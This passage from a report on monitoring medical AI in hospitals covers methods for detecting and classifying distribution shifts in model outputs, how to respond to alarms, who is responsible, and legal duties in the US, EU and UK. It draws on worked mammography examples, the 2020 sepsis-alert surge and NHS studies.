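About 4.4% of flags are correct in both programmes, so reviewing flags could not reveal that programme B misses 11 times as many cancers. A random sample of 200 unflagged women should include about 3 missed cancers in programme B and probably none in programme A. Reviewers would still have to see what the AI missed, and some of these cancers will be invisible on the mammogram. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends such random checks and warns that waiting for reports of harm is unlikely to be enough,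 because staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

### Identifying the type of shift automatically

The seven checks take staff time. Roschewitz and colleagues (2025) automated part of this work with a procedure that classifies a shift as a prevalence shift, a covariate shift or a mixture of the two. The procedure needs a baseline with known diagnoses, but it doesn't need diagnoses for the new patients.

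1. Compare the new outputs and image features with the baseline, using the combined test described earlier. If there is no significant difference, stop.
2. Assume for the moment that only prevalence has changed, and estimate the new prevalence from the AI's outputs.
3. Resample the baseline so that it has the estimated prevalence. If the estimate is 13%, for example, draw a new baseline in which 13% of women have cancer.
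4. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ significantly, call it a prevalence shift.
5. If they still differ, a covariate shift is present. Compare the new outputs with the resampled baseline. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed too and the shift is mixed. Otherwise, it is a covariate shift only.

For step 2, let p(i|x) be the AI's probability that image x belongs to class i, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", and let wᵢ be the new prevalence of that class divided by the old. The procedure searches for the values of w that bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible:

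old prevalence of class i = average over the new images of p(i|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j|x)

Dividing by the sum gives less weight to images that have become more common. With the right values of w, the reweighted new images have the same mix of classes as the baseline.

In the screening example, an estimate based on the flag rate would put prevalence at about 13% whatever caused the flag rate to rise. If the cause was new scanner software, the estimate would be badly wrong. Step 4 should reveal the error, because adding more old cancer images to the baseline wouldn't make it look like images from the new software.

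Step 5 is less reliable. If the AI returned only flags, the resampled baseline would by construction have the same flag rate as the new images, so the procedure would label a pure scanner fault as a mixed shift. Full scores make this mistake less likely because real cancers tend to add very high scores, while false positives may cluster just above the threshold.

With 500 new images, Roschewitz and colleagues' procedure correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of shifts that combined a change in prevalence with a change in the mix of men and women. For mammograms, they used 250 examinations of four images each, which the example clinic would collect in half a week. In the longer version of the study, which added another set of chest X-rays, the procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. The baselines in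 that version held 1,000 to 2,000 images, or 1,000 examinations for mammography.

These are good results, but many of the shifts were large. In one test, the share of chest X-rays with pneumonia rose from 4% to 30%. The procedure assumes that the AI's probabilities were reliable on the baseline and that, in a prevalence shift, diseased and healthy patients each look the same as before. It cannot identify concept drift as the cause. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, since both are covariate shifts, so the hospital would still need to split the data by machine and compare case mix.

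### How the wrong remedy does harm

A hospital that has correctly identified a prevalence shift can recalculate the AI's probabilities without retraining it. The usual method multiplies each patient's odds of disease by the ratio of the population's new odds to its old odds. If prevalence rises from 1% to 13.4%, this ratio is about 15, and a woman's estimated risk of 5% becomes 45%.

If scanner software caused the extra flags, that correction would be a serious mistake. Prevalence would still be 1%, but the AI would report a 45% risk for women it previously put at 5%. If it flagged women by their corrected risk and kept the old threshold, it would recall even more healthy women. Similarly, *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option after the hospital has investigated the cause, not as an automatic response to every shift.

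The opposite mistake is to treat a prevalence shift as a scanner fault. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a remedy for scanner changes called unsupervised prediction alignment. It replaces each new score with the baseline score of the same rank:

aligned score = F₀⁻¹(Fₜ(s))

Here Fₜ(s) is the share of new scores at or below s, and F₀⁻¹ gives the baseline score with the same share at or below it. Suppose 89.2% of new scores are at or below 0.7 and 89.2% of baseline scores are at or below 0.5. A new score of 0.7 then becomes 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.5, the flag rate returns to its usual 10.8%. The method fits a separate correction for each scanner, so an upgrade to one does not affect the others.

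The researchers set a threshold on images from Hologic machines in the UK, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity, and then applied the AI to images from three other manufacturers' machines. They measured accuracy with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). On an IMS Giotto machine in Hungary, alignment raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE machines, the index barely changed, from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640. Alignment largely restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false positives on those two machines, but did not reduce the sum of the two error rates. About 250 examinations from the new machine were enough to fit the alignment.

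Alignment keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot repair an AI that has become worse at ranking them. It also assumes that prevalence is roughly unchanged. Suppose prevalence in the screening example really has risen to 13.4%. Of every 10,000 women, about 1,340 have cancer, and the unaligned AI correctly flags about 1,200 of them. Alignment cuts the number of flags from 2,070 to 1,080. Even if every remaining flag were correct, the AI would miss about 260 cancers, compared with about 130 without alignment. The flag-rate chart would still return to normal, so the alarm would stop.

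Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues warn against aligning scores automatically when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days between detection and correction so that someone can look for other explanations. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the baseline to match it before aligning the scores.

### Separating harmful from harmless shifts

Even a correctly identified shift may do no harm. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed to raise an alarm only when a model has become less accurate. It compares the model with many alternative versions that fit the old data about equally well. The versions should mostly agree on patients like those in the old data, but they can differ more on unfamiliar patients because the old data constrain those predictions less.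 Widespread disagreement is therefore a sign that the model's predictions may no longer be reliable.

To produce the alternatives, D3M learns a range of plausible settings for the model's last layer instead of a single setting. It then draws 5,000 sets of predictions for a batch of m patients. The disagreement rate of each set k is

Dₖ = (number of patients for whom set k differs from the model's main prediction) / m

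D3M keeps the largest of the 5,000 disagreement rates. It repeats this on 1,000 random batches of old patients to measure how much disagreement is normal. It raises an alarm if a new batch's largest rate is in the top 5% of those from the old batches, or another share the user chooses. This step needs neither diagnoses nor the original training data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. D3M monitored a model that used 900 pieces of information to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained the model on data up to 2017 and applied it to each half-year until the end of 2021. This period included the first half of 2020, when 14-day mortality rose to 4.5% from 3.5% in the previous half-year. The model's performance hardly fell over the whole period, and D3M raised few false alarms. On the project's web page, they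 report that methods based on distances between distributions often flagged the changes in the data.

To test a harmful shift, a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to groups with a growing share of patients over 85. The model's performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change more often as the share of older patients grew. The other methods detected it too, so D3M's advantage in the hospital data was that it ignored a harmless shift. The age change was extreme, with 14-day mortality of 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, so the experiment doesn't show how well D3M would separate a mildly harmful shift from a harmless one.

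D3M gave erratic results on small batches. On a heart disease dataset, it detected a harmful shift 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20, 69% with 50 and 99% with 200. These averages include only training runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on unseen old data was below 10%, so a user would need to make the same check before relying on it. D3M also needs access to the model's internals, which a hospital rarely has for a commercial product.

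Nguyen and colleagues proved two guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that can search through every model that fits the old data well. With enough training data, its false-alarm rate under a harmless shift is close to the chosen level. If there are also enough new patients, it detects a harmful shift with high probability, as long as the maximum possible disagreement is larger on the new patients than on the old. The proofs cover yes/no predictions and covariate shifts, in which the correct answer for a given patient does not change. The working version samples alternative models instead of searching for the best one, so its results are noisier.

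If the original model was poorly trained, the alternatives may disagree more on the old patients than on the new ones, even though the model has become less accurate. The chance of an alarm is then barely higher than the false-alarm rate, no matter how many patients the hospital tests.

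## Acting on an alarm and who is responsible

Finding the cause of an alarm can take days or weeks, and the AI keeps reading scans in the meantime. The hospital therefore has to choose a first response before it knows the cause, and change that response as the investigation rules out possible explanations.

### Graded responses

| Response | When it fits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | The change is small and probably harmless | Patients stay exposed if the cause is a fault |
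| Warn users | Clinicians make the final decision and can spot the suspected error | Busy staff may overlook the warning |
| Add human review | Reviewers can see the errors and have time to look | The wrong kind of review misses the fault |
| Change the threshold | All scores have moved, but the AI still ranks patients as well as before | It can hide a loss of accuracy |
| Return to the old version | The shift began with an update to the AI | It does nothing about a changed scanner or population |
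| Switch off | Errors could do serious harm and nobody would catch them | Patients lose any benefit from the AI |

A warning works best when it is specific. "Since Monday the AI has flagged twice as many mammograms from machine 3" is more useful to a radiologist than a notice that the AI is under investigation.

The right kind of human review depends on the suspected error. In the screening example, the clinic reads 500 mammograms a week and the AI normally flags 54. If specificity falls from 90% to 80%, the AI flags about 104, and a radiologist who checks each one can stop many unnecessary recalls. If the AI instead starts missing half the cancers, checking its flags doesn't help, because the missed cancers are among the nearly 450 mammograms a week that it did not flag. Somebody would have to read all of those.

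A department can switch off an AI for some patients and keep using it for others. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hypothetical AI that moves abnormal head CT scans up the radiologist's list. The AI fails to prioritise a child with bleeding in the skull because its maker did not design it for children. The department keeps the AI for adults and puts every child's head scan at the top of the list.

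### Stopping a useful AI or running a faulty one

Both choices can harm patients. Let B be the weekly benefit of a working AI compared with the fallback, H the weekly harm of a faulty one compared with the same fallback, and p the probability that the AI is faulty. Pausing it does less harm on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means

p > B/(B + H)

Suppose a working AI helps radiologists find one extra cancer a month, while the suspected fault would make them miss three they would otherwise have found. The hospital should pause the AI once the probability of a fault exceeds 25%. Some faulty systems are still better than the fallback. An AI that raises twice as many false flags but finds as many cancers as before may be one of them, if radiologists can handle the extra work.

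A hospital that keeps a suspect AI running because of its benefits will rarely have measurements of those benefits to support the decision. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that researchers had evaluated only three of the cleared devices for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The others may still help patients.

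Pausing the AI also does less harm when the work can wait. A screening clinic can hold a week's mammograms and run them through the repaired AI before sending out results, but a sepsis alert is useless if it arrives a week late.

### Limits, decision-makers and a fallback

The people who respond to an alarm may have chosen the AI or come to depend on it, and they can find a harmless explanation for almost any change. Thresholds agreed in advance make an alarm harder to dismiss. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a warning threshold, which signals concern, and a higher action threshold, which triggers an intervention. For the screening clinic, the warning threshold could be the simple chart's upper limit of 15.0%. The action threshold could be based on staffing, so if radiologists can review at most 100 flags a week, it should be no higher than 20%.

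Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that screening systems can tolerate more false positives when these mainly create extra work. Systems for diagnosis or triage may need much tighter limits, because even a small rise in missed disease can endanger patients. Rotalinti and colleagues also expect thresholds to change as the consequences of drift become clearer. Changing thresholds between alarms is safer than changing them during one.

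Someone also needs the authority to act. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should decide who has this authority before they introduce AI. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides the authority into three decisions: overriding the AI immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to restart. Each decision needs a named person and a deputy, since a fault can appear at night or during a holiday. The restart decision also needs written conditions, such as a successful replay of stored cases and a week of normal results in silent running.

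A clinic needs a fallback that works in practice. If the AI has replaced one of two human readers at the screening clinic, switching it off adds 500 readings a week, which would take a radiologist more than eight hours at one minute each. A clinic that no longer has the staff to do these readings cannot safely switch off the AI, even if its protocol allows it. A drill in which staff work without the AI for a morning would reveal the shortage before a real fault occurs.

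### Budgeting alarms across many systems

Even rare false alarms add up when a hospital runs many charts. A hospital with 20 AI systems and five charts for each has 100 charts. If each chart raises one false alarm every 370 weeks, the hospital gets about 14 false alarms a year. If each takes five hours to investigate, staff spend about 70 hours a year on them.

The hospital can start with the number of false alarms it can handle each year and work out the average interval needed between false alarms on each chart. The expected number a year is the number of charts divided by that interval in years, so limiting 100 charts to an average of six false alarms a year requires an interval of nearly 17 years on each. The hospital can also set different intervals for different charts. If 20 of them track dangerous failures, it could allow each of those one false alarm every five years on average,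 or four a year in total. The other 80 could share the remaining two a year, with one every 40 years each.

The low-risk charts would then detect changes more slowly, although the added delay is usually small for large shifts. The Royal College of Radiologists similarly advises departments to match the depth and frequency of monitoring to the clinical risk, so that monitoring doesn't cancel out the time the AI saves.

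One event can also trigger alarms on many charts at once. If an image archive fails and eight systems raise alarms on the same morning, the hospital should open a single investigation.

### What a new threshold can hide

Raising the threshold will bring a high flag rate back to normal whatever caused the rise, but whether it also restores accuracy depends on how the scores changed.

If new scanner software adds the same amount to every score, raising the threshold by that amount reverses the effect, and the AI again finds 90 of every 100 cancers. Now suppose the software raises healthy women's scores and also blurs the signs of cancer, so that the two groups' scores overlap more. The table shows this second case for 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. It assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

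| | Before the fault | After the fault | After raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 10.8% | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Cancers flagged | 90 | 75 | 59 |
| Healthy women flagged | 990 | 1,995 | 1,021 |

The new threshold returns the flag rate to exactly its old level, and the alarm stops. But the AI now misses 41 cancers, compared with 25 before the threshold changed and 10 when it was working properly. A chart of the flag rate would look the same after a successful recalibration.

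The hospital therefore needs cases with known diagnoses from the changed machine before it accepts a new threshold. Thirty confirmed cancers would usually be enough here, since the AI should flag about 27 of them if it has recovered and about 18 if it has not. The example clinic sees about five women with cancer a week, so collecting 30 would take at least six weeks. The Aberdeen researchers' recalibration is convincing because they checked how many known cancers the AI flagged at its new thresholds.

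A new threshold can also be the wrong response when the AI is working well. Rotalinti and colleagues note that a change in the patients can push more of them over a treatment threshold while the model still ranks them correctly. If the new patients really are sicker, raising the threshold would deny some of them treatment they need. Because changing the threshold affects safety, they describe the maker doing it on clinical advice. A hospital shouldn't change the threshold on its own just to stop an alarm.

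### The Royal College's guidance

The Royal College of Radiologists' March 2026 guidance for UK radiology and cancer departments advises each department to name one person to be responsible for monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director. The guidance covers AI used in imaging but not language-model tools.

The work begins with an inventory. UK radiation regulations already require providers to list software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The list must give the company, the product, the current version, the year the department first installed the software, and the year it installed that version. Investigating an alarm requires more precise dates than these. The College suggests adding other AI devices to the list, which would cover MRI and ultrasound.

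The College then groups what to monitor under people, process and product. Departments should check whether staff use the AI as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether it detects findings accurately. Measuring accuracy requires regular audits against a reference standard, ideally pathology results or the patient's final outcome. The College says departments can use the flag rate and turnaround time as proxies to detect drift between full audits.

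The College's worked example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. If disagreement between the AI and the human readers rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department could review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. The College also lists temporary suspension as a possible response to rising disagreement or falling sensitivity.

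A rise in disagreements from 3% to 8% of cases could easily be chance if each audit covers 100 cases, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation if each covers 500. Disagreement also doesn't show who is wrong.

The College tells departments to report incidents through the hospital's own system and to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), whether or not the vendor is involved. These include events that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment and events that almost caused an injury. The College also keeps a registry that shows which hospitals use the same AI, so a department with an unexplained shift can ask others whether they have seen it.

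### Judging drift by speed, size, cause and impact

The expert group hosted by the MHRA, whose views Rotalinti and colleagues report, proposed four questions for judging how serious a drift is.

- **Speed:** did the change happen suddenly or gradually, and in which direction? A fall in sensitivity raises different concerns from a fall in specificity.
- **Size:** how large is the change in accuracy, or how many patients would receive different care because of it?
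- **Cause:** did the population, clinical practice, measurement or labelling change?
- **Impact:** what could happen to patients, and does the drift create legal, ethical or practical problems?

A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system may justify suspending it at once, investigating urgently and notifying the authorities. For a small, gradual drift in a screening system, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. The group adds that a fast response need not be drastic. In Aberdeen, for example, changing the thresholds was enough.

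Including legal impact can change how a drift is judged, because a drift that barely affects overall accuracy may still disadvantage one ethnic group or make the use of patients' data unfair under UK data protection law. The framework is a consensus view, and those who apply it set the numerical limits themselves.

### Legal duties in December 2026

In the US, the EU and the UK, makers have the main legal duty to monitor medical AI. None of the general rules below requires anyone to chart the AI's outputs, but a maker could use such charts to meet a broader duty.

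| | Makers | Hospitals | Monitoring of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Must manage risks and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device | No general requirement; the FDA can require a performance monitoring plan for some devices |
| EU | Must monitor high-risk AI after sale once those rules apply | Must monitor its operation according to the maker's instructions once those rules apply | The AI Act prescribes no particular method |
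| UK | Must run a surveillance system throughout the device's lifetime | Must keep an inventory of imaging software that uses ionising radiation, and manage clinical risks | The Royal College recommends it as a proxy between audits |

**United States.** In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA says makers should look for changes in performance and in the data their devices receive. It generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It can require a plan for a particular type of device, or make one a condition of approval for devices that go through its full approval process. The draft's list of possible causes of trouble to monitor includes changes in patients, inputs and users' behaviour, but not the distribution of outputs.

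The guidance still has no legal force. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA also asked for views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026).

Some hospital AI falls outside these rules because the FDA regulates only a subset of health care AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Models that a hospital builds for itself are a disputed case, since the hospital is both maker and user. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop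 and use, so that these models are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

**European Union.** Rotalinti and colleagues expect the EU AI Act to treat most medical AI as high-risk, which brings duties for both makers and hospitals. Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it according to the maker's instructions. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, though seasonal comparisons need longer records. If they have reason to think the AI presents a risk to health or safety, they must suspend it and inform the maker and the authorities. Rotalinti and colleagues say the requirements phase in until August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules, so hospitals should check the current dates.

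**United Kingdom.** The Royal College of Radiologists explains that makers must run a surveillance system, proportionate to the device's risk, that monitors performance and analyses feedback. NHS providers must manage the clinical risks of the software they deploy and make sure the maker's surveillance system is suitable. The College's advice on flag rates is professional guidance and does not bind hospitals as the regulations do.

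### Pre-agreed changes and the ECRI project

A maker that discovers a fault may need the regulator's permission to change the AI, which can prolong the problem. In the US, a maker can reduce this delay by agreeing a predetermined change control plan with the FDA in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. In a webinar, the FDA said that a change consistent with an authorised plan does not need a further application.

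For a mammography AI, the plan could allow a new threshold after a scanner upgrade. It could specify how many examinations and confirmed cancers the maker's test must include, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. If the AI failed that test, the maker could not use the plan to release the new threshold. The maker has to anticipate the change, so a plan doesn't cover every emergency. Some corrections need no application even without a plan.

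The FDA is also looking for better ways to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals. In November 2026 Schabacker announced that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating them in everyday use. ECRI (2026) published its own announcement on 3 December and is looking for US hospitals to take part. Health Data Management reports that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals, so it is too early to say whether the framework will include output monitoring.

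The contract complements a network for reporting device problems, which ECRI (2026) expanded in August to cover errors involving AI. Those reports depend on somebody noticing an error, whereas the FDA project aims to measure how devices perform over time.

### Who pays and who holds the data

Rotalinti and colleagues say that emerging guidance makes device makers or software providers primarily responsible for monitoring and managing drift, while regulators enforce that duty through audits and other checks. Regulators don't usually monitor devices continuously themselves.

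Makers can reply that they do not run the hospitals. The FDA accepts that a maker cannot fully control the places where its device operates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's safety goals but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber, which represents health systems as well as device makers, also asks the FDA to consider what is feasible for clinical staff.

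Hospitals are short of money and equipment. The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents the doctors who would do much of the work, says that local monitoring needs infrastructure, expertise and funding, but does not say who should provide the money. Some NHS trusts lack the software to automate their audits, and the College suggests that they review smaller samples by hand.

There is a good case for makers to pay for the basic monitoring software, because they can build it once and use it at every hospital. But a maker has a commercial reason to blame an alarm on the hospital's scanners or patients. A hospital that pays for its own checks is more independent, though a small hospital may not be able to afford them. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, argues that moving oversight from approval into real-world use will benefit patients and developers only if somebody enforces and funds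 the monitoring properly.

The hospital and the AI's maker each hold only part of the data. The hospital has the diagnoses, patient records and dates of scanner upgrades. The maker knows when it changed the AI and may be able to compare outputs across many hospitals. If a scanner upgrade doubles the flag rate at three hospitals, each hospital sees only its own unexplained jump, while the maker may see all three without knowing about the upgrades. A separate company may also run the platform that connects the AI to the hospital. The Royal College advises departments to ask which supplier is responsible for producing the monitoring data.

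Privacy rules limit data sharing. The College notes that makers may lack complete information on patients' ethnicity or deprivation, which makes it harder for them to detect a fault that affects only one group. A hospital can use the purchase contract to require access to raw scores, advance notice of updates and a minimum storage period for logs, and to specify who pays to investigate an alarm.

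## Whether monitoring warns before clinicians notice

Output monitoring gives an early warning only if its alarm comes before clinicians notice the problem. Radiologists and nurses are good at spotting some faults and bad at spotting others, so whether the alarm comes first depends heavily on what has gone wrong.

### Why clinicians miss shifts

Each clinician sees only a small share of what an AI produces. If ten radiologists split the 500 mammograms that the example clinic reads each week, each sees five or six flags a week at the normal flag rate of 10.8%. If specificity slips from 90% to 88%, each sees one more. One radiologist's weekly total already varies by about two flags through chance, so none of them is likely to notice. A CUSUM that tracks the whole clinic's flags would detect the ten extra flags a week in about six weeks.

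Clinicians also judge cases one at a time. A false flag on a single mammogram usually has a harmless explanation, such as a fold of skin, so the radiologist dismisses it. A pattern of false flags becomes visible only when somebody counts the dismissals across many mammograms.

Some faults affect too few cases for anyone to see a pattern. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues compared a model's logged predictions of missed appointments with attendance records. The model had predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions.

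Staff who receive frequent alerts may stop reading them, and are then unlikely to notice when the alerts change. In the tetanus study in Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians ignored alerts more often in patients with the most severe disease. Noori and colleagues suggest alert fatigue as one possible reason, although the patients' decline may already have been obvious.

Users can also come to trust a tool too much, which researchers call automation bias. A radiologist who has stopped checking the AI's "normal" results will not notice when some are wrong.

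Other faults can make patients seem to be doing better than they are. BEACON, the intensive care model in Bern, gave low scores when its lactate data were old, which could make a deteriorating patient seem to be improving. The researchers found this fault only when they analysed the log.

### Why clinicians sometimes notice first

Clinicians have a big advantage over a chart of outputs because they form their own opinion of each case. In the screening example, a fault that halves the AI's sensitivity takes about 17 months to show up in the flag rate. The clinic sees about five women with cancer a week. Before the fault, the AI missed about one every two weeks, and with the fault it would miss nearly three a week. If the radiologists found 80% of the cancers the AI missed and recorded each one, they would list about nine in four weeks, compared with one or two normally.

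That would be hard to overlook, but it requires radiologists to read the images before seeing the AI's answer, and somebody to keep the list. The 80% figure may also be too high, because cancers that the AI misses may be hard for people to see as well.

Staff also notice quickly when a result is absurd or missing. One wrong answer in 500 barely changes a monitoring chart, but the doctor who receives it may report it within minutes. Staff also notice a sudden rise in workload. If a nurse who usually gets five alerts a shift starts getting ten, a complaint could reach the AI team the same day, before the next weekly chart is due.

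Before anyone analysed the log, intensive care staff in Bern reported that BEACON raised many alarms just after patients arrived. Noori and colleagues then found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors are paying close attention anyway. The hospital stopped sending doctors the alarms from that hour.

### The sepsis alerts of 2020

The most detailed published figures on a shift that clinicians reported come from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from an earlier version of the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses complained that there were too many. The pause came between three and four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 hospitalisation.

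In 2021, Wong and colleagues published alert figures from 24 hospitals in four US health systems, including Michigan's, for November 2019 to April 2020. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the data so that day 0 began the week of the first COVID-19 case.

The share of inpatients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Over the same period, the number of inpatients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%.

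| Week starting | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days −56 to −7 (eight weeks) | 10,001 to 10,364 | 863 to 983 | 8.5% to 9.6% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Nobody charted these figures at the time, but they are enough to work out what a simple control chart would have shown. Many patients stay for several days and count more than once, so the usual formula, which assumes independent cases, does not apply. The limits here are instead based on the variation over the eight weeks before the first case. Flag rates in those weeks averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, so limits three standard deviations either side are 7.7% and 10.3%. The same method gives limits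 of 794 and 1,047 alerts per day.

The flag rate crossed its upper limit in the week starting on day 7, when it reached 10.6%. The number of alerts was still normal that week, at 911 a day. The alert count stayed just inside its limit the following week and crossed it only in the week starting on day 21.

A hospital would have had the complete figures for days 7 to 13 on day 14, one to two weeks before the pause, which came three to four weeks after the first case. A weekly chart of alert counts would have triggered an alarm on day 28, no earlier than the pause.

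This is a promising result for the flag rate, but it does not show that a chart would have signaled a problem before the nurses did. The nurses complained before the hospital paused the alerts, and Wong and colleagues do not report when the complaints began. If the first one came a week or two before the pause, the chart's lead shrinks or disappears.

The calculation also benefits from hindsight, because the table lines up the hospitals by a date that nobody knew in advance. The table pools 24 hospitals and does not give separate figures for Michigan. The flag rate generally rose at the larger hospitals, but the pattern was more mixed at the smaller ones.

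Eight weeks is also too short a baseline to estimate the standard deviation precisely. As a result, chance alone would put about 2.5% of weeks outside limits like these, or one false alarm roughly every nine months. If the hospital knew the normal variation exactly, the rate would be 0.27%, or one false alarm roughly every seven years.

The early crossing came from a fall in the number of patients. Between the week before the first case and the week starting on day 7, the number of inpatients dropped by about 1,600 as hospitals cancelled planned surgery. If none of those patients would have had an alert, the earlier week's 894 daily alerts would give a flag rate of 10.4% among the remaining 8,593. The chart could therefore have raised its alarm even if the model's output for every remaining patient was the same as before. The fall in patients is not enough to explain the flag rate by day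 21, when the same 894 alerts would give a rate of 13.5% but the actual rate was 20.5%.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. The patients had changed, and more than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But even correct alerts could be a burden, because many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis.

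By day 14, everyone in these hospitals already knew about the pandemic, but an alarm could still have shown them that the share of patients with alerts was climbing, a week or two before the total number of alerts rose sharply. They would have had time to reconsider the threshold or decide which alerts nurses could safely ignore.

### The two-trust NHS study

Luis and colleagues built FAMOS to give hospitals this kind of warning during everyday work. In their September 2026 study, they simulated live use at two NHS trusts by running stored chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI products. On average, results appeared on the monitoring dashboard 20 seconds after an image entered the platform.

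For each finding that a product could report, the researchers used risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to look for a doubling or a halving of the odds of a positive result. The charts allowed for patients' age and sex but not for other differences between them. Most findings at the first trust stayed stable, and four triggered an alarm:

- The first product reported hazy areas in the upper lungs more often than expected.
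- It reported calcium in the aortic arch less often.
- It also reported an unfolded aorta, a common change with age, less often.
- The second product reported masses in the middle of the chest more often.

Chance could explain some or all of these alarms. The researchers set each limit to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not correct for the number of charts. If each of the two products reported 20 findings, with a separate chart for each direction, there would be 80 charts, and about four would raise a false alarm. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance.

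The second trust has no output results at all, because of the 30-day storage limit mentioned earlier.

The study also tracked how often readers agreed with the AI. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months, accepting or rejecting the AI's findings. At the first trust, experienced reporting radiographers worked in dedicated sessions, and their agreement did not rise. At the second, senior trainee radiologists fitted the sessions around clinical duties and on-call shifts. Their agreement rose from about 70% to just over 80%, according to the researchers' statistical model.

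The trainees may have stopped checking the AI carefully, which would also make them slower to notice a fault, or they may equally have learned when it was right. The study had no confirmed diagnoses for these X-rays, so its data could not show which explanation was right. No reader's agreement crossed a control limit, and four readers per trust are too few to separate the effect of the workplace from differences between individuals.

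Luis and colleagues showed that hospitals can run this kind of monitoring on products from different vendors. They could not measure whether it gives an early warning, because neither vendor updated its product during the study, there was no known fault to find, and nobody was using the AI's results to treat patients.

### Who noticed three other changes

Radiologists at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center were the first to notice a shift in an AI's performance after an update, Carey reports in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*. The AI measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease, on CT scans taken to screen for lung cancer. The vendor had replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 under a predetermined change control plan. After the radiologists noticed the shift, the team compared the two versions on scans that 110 patients had in November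 2025.

In patients without stents, the average calcium score fell 36%, from 452.7 with the old version to 288.5 with the new one. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate category to the minimal one, and one moved from severe to minimal. The new version recognised 8 of 10 stents, while the old version recognised none. Radiologists preferred the old version in most cases, but the hospital could not switch back automatically and was discussing the next step with the vendor.

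A chart of the average score might not have detected the drop any faster, because calcium scores vary widely between patients. If their standard deviation were 700, a test of the average would need about 140 patients, more than the study's 110, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop this large. Running the same scans through both versions needs far fewer patients, because it removes the differences between patients. A hospital with access to both versions could make that comparison before an update goes live.

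The Royal College of Radiologists describes discrepancies in the number and size of lung nodules that appeared shortly after an update to software that measures them on CT scans. It does not identify who saw the discrepancies first, so it is hard to tell whether monitoring warned before clinicians noticed. The department then audited scans that both versions had analysed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up.

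The audit therefore measured a problem that someone had already noticed. A chart of the average nodule count might not have shown the problem if increases in some patients cancelled out decreases in others.

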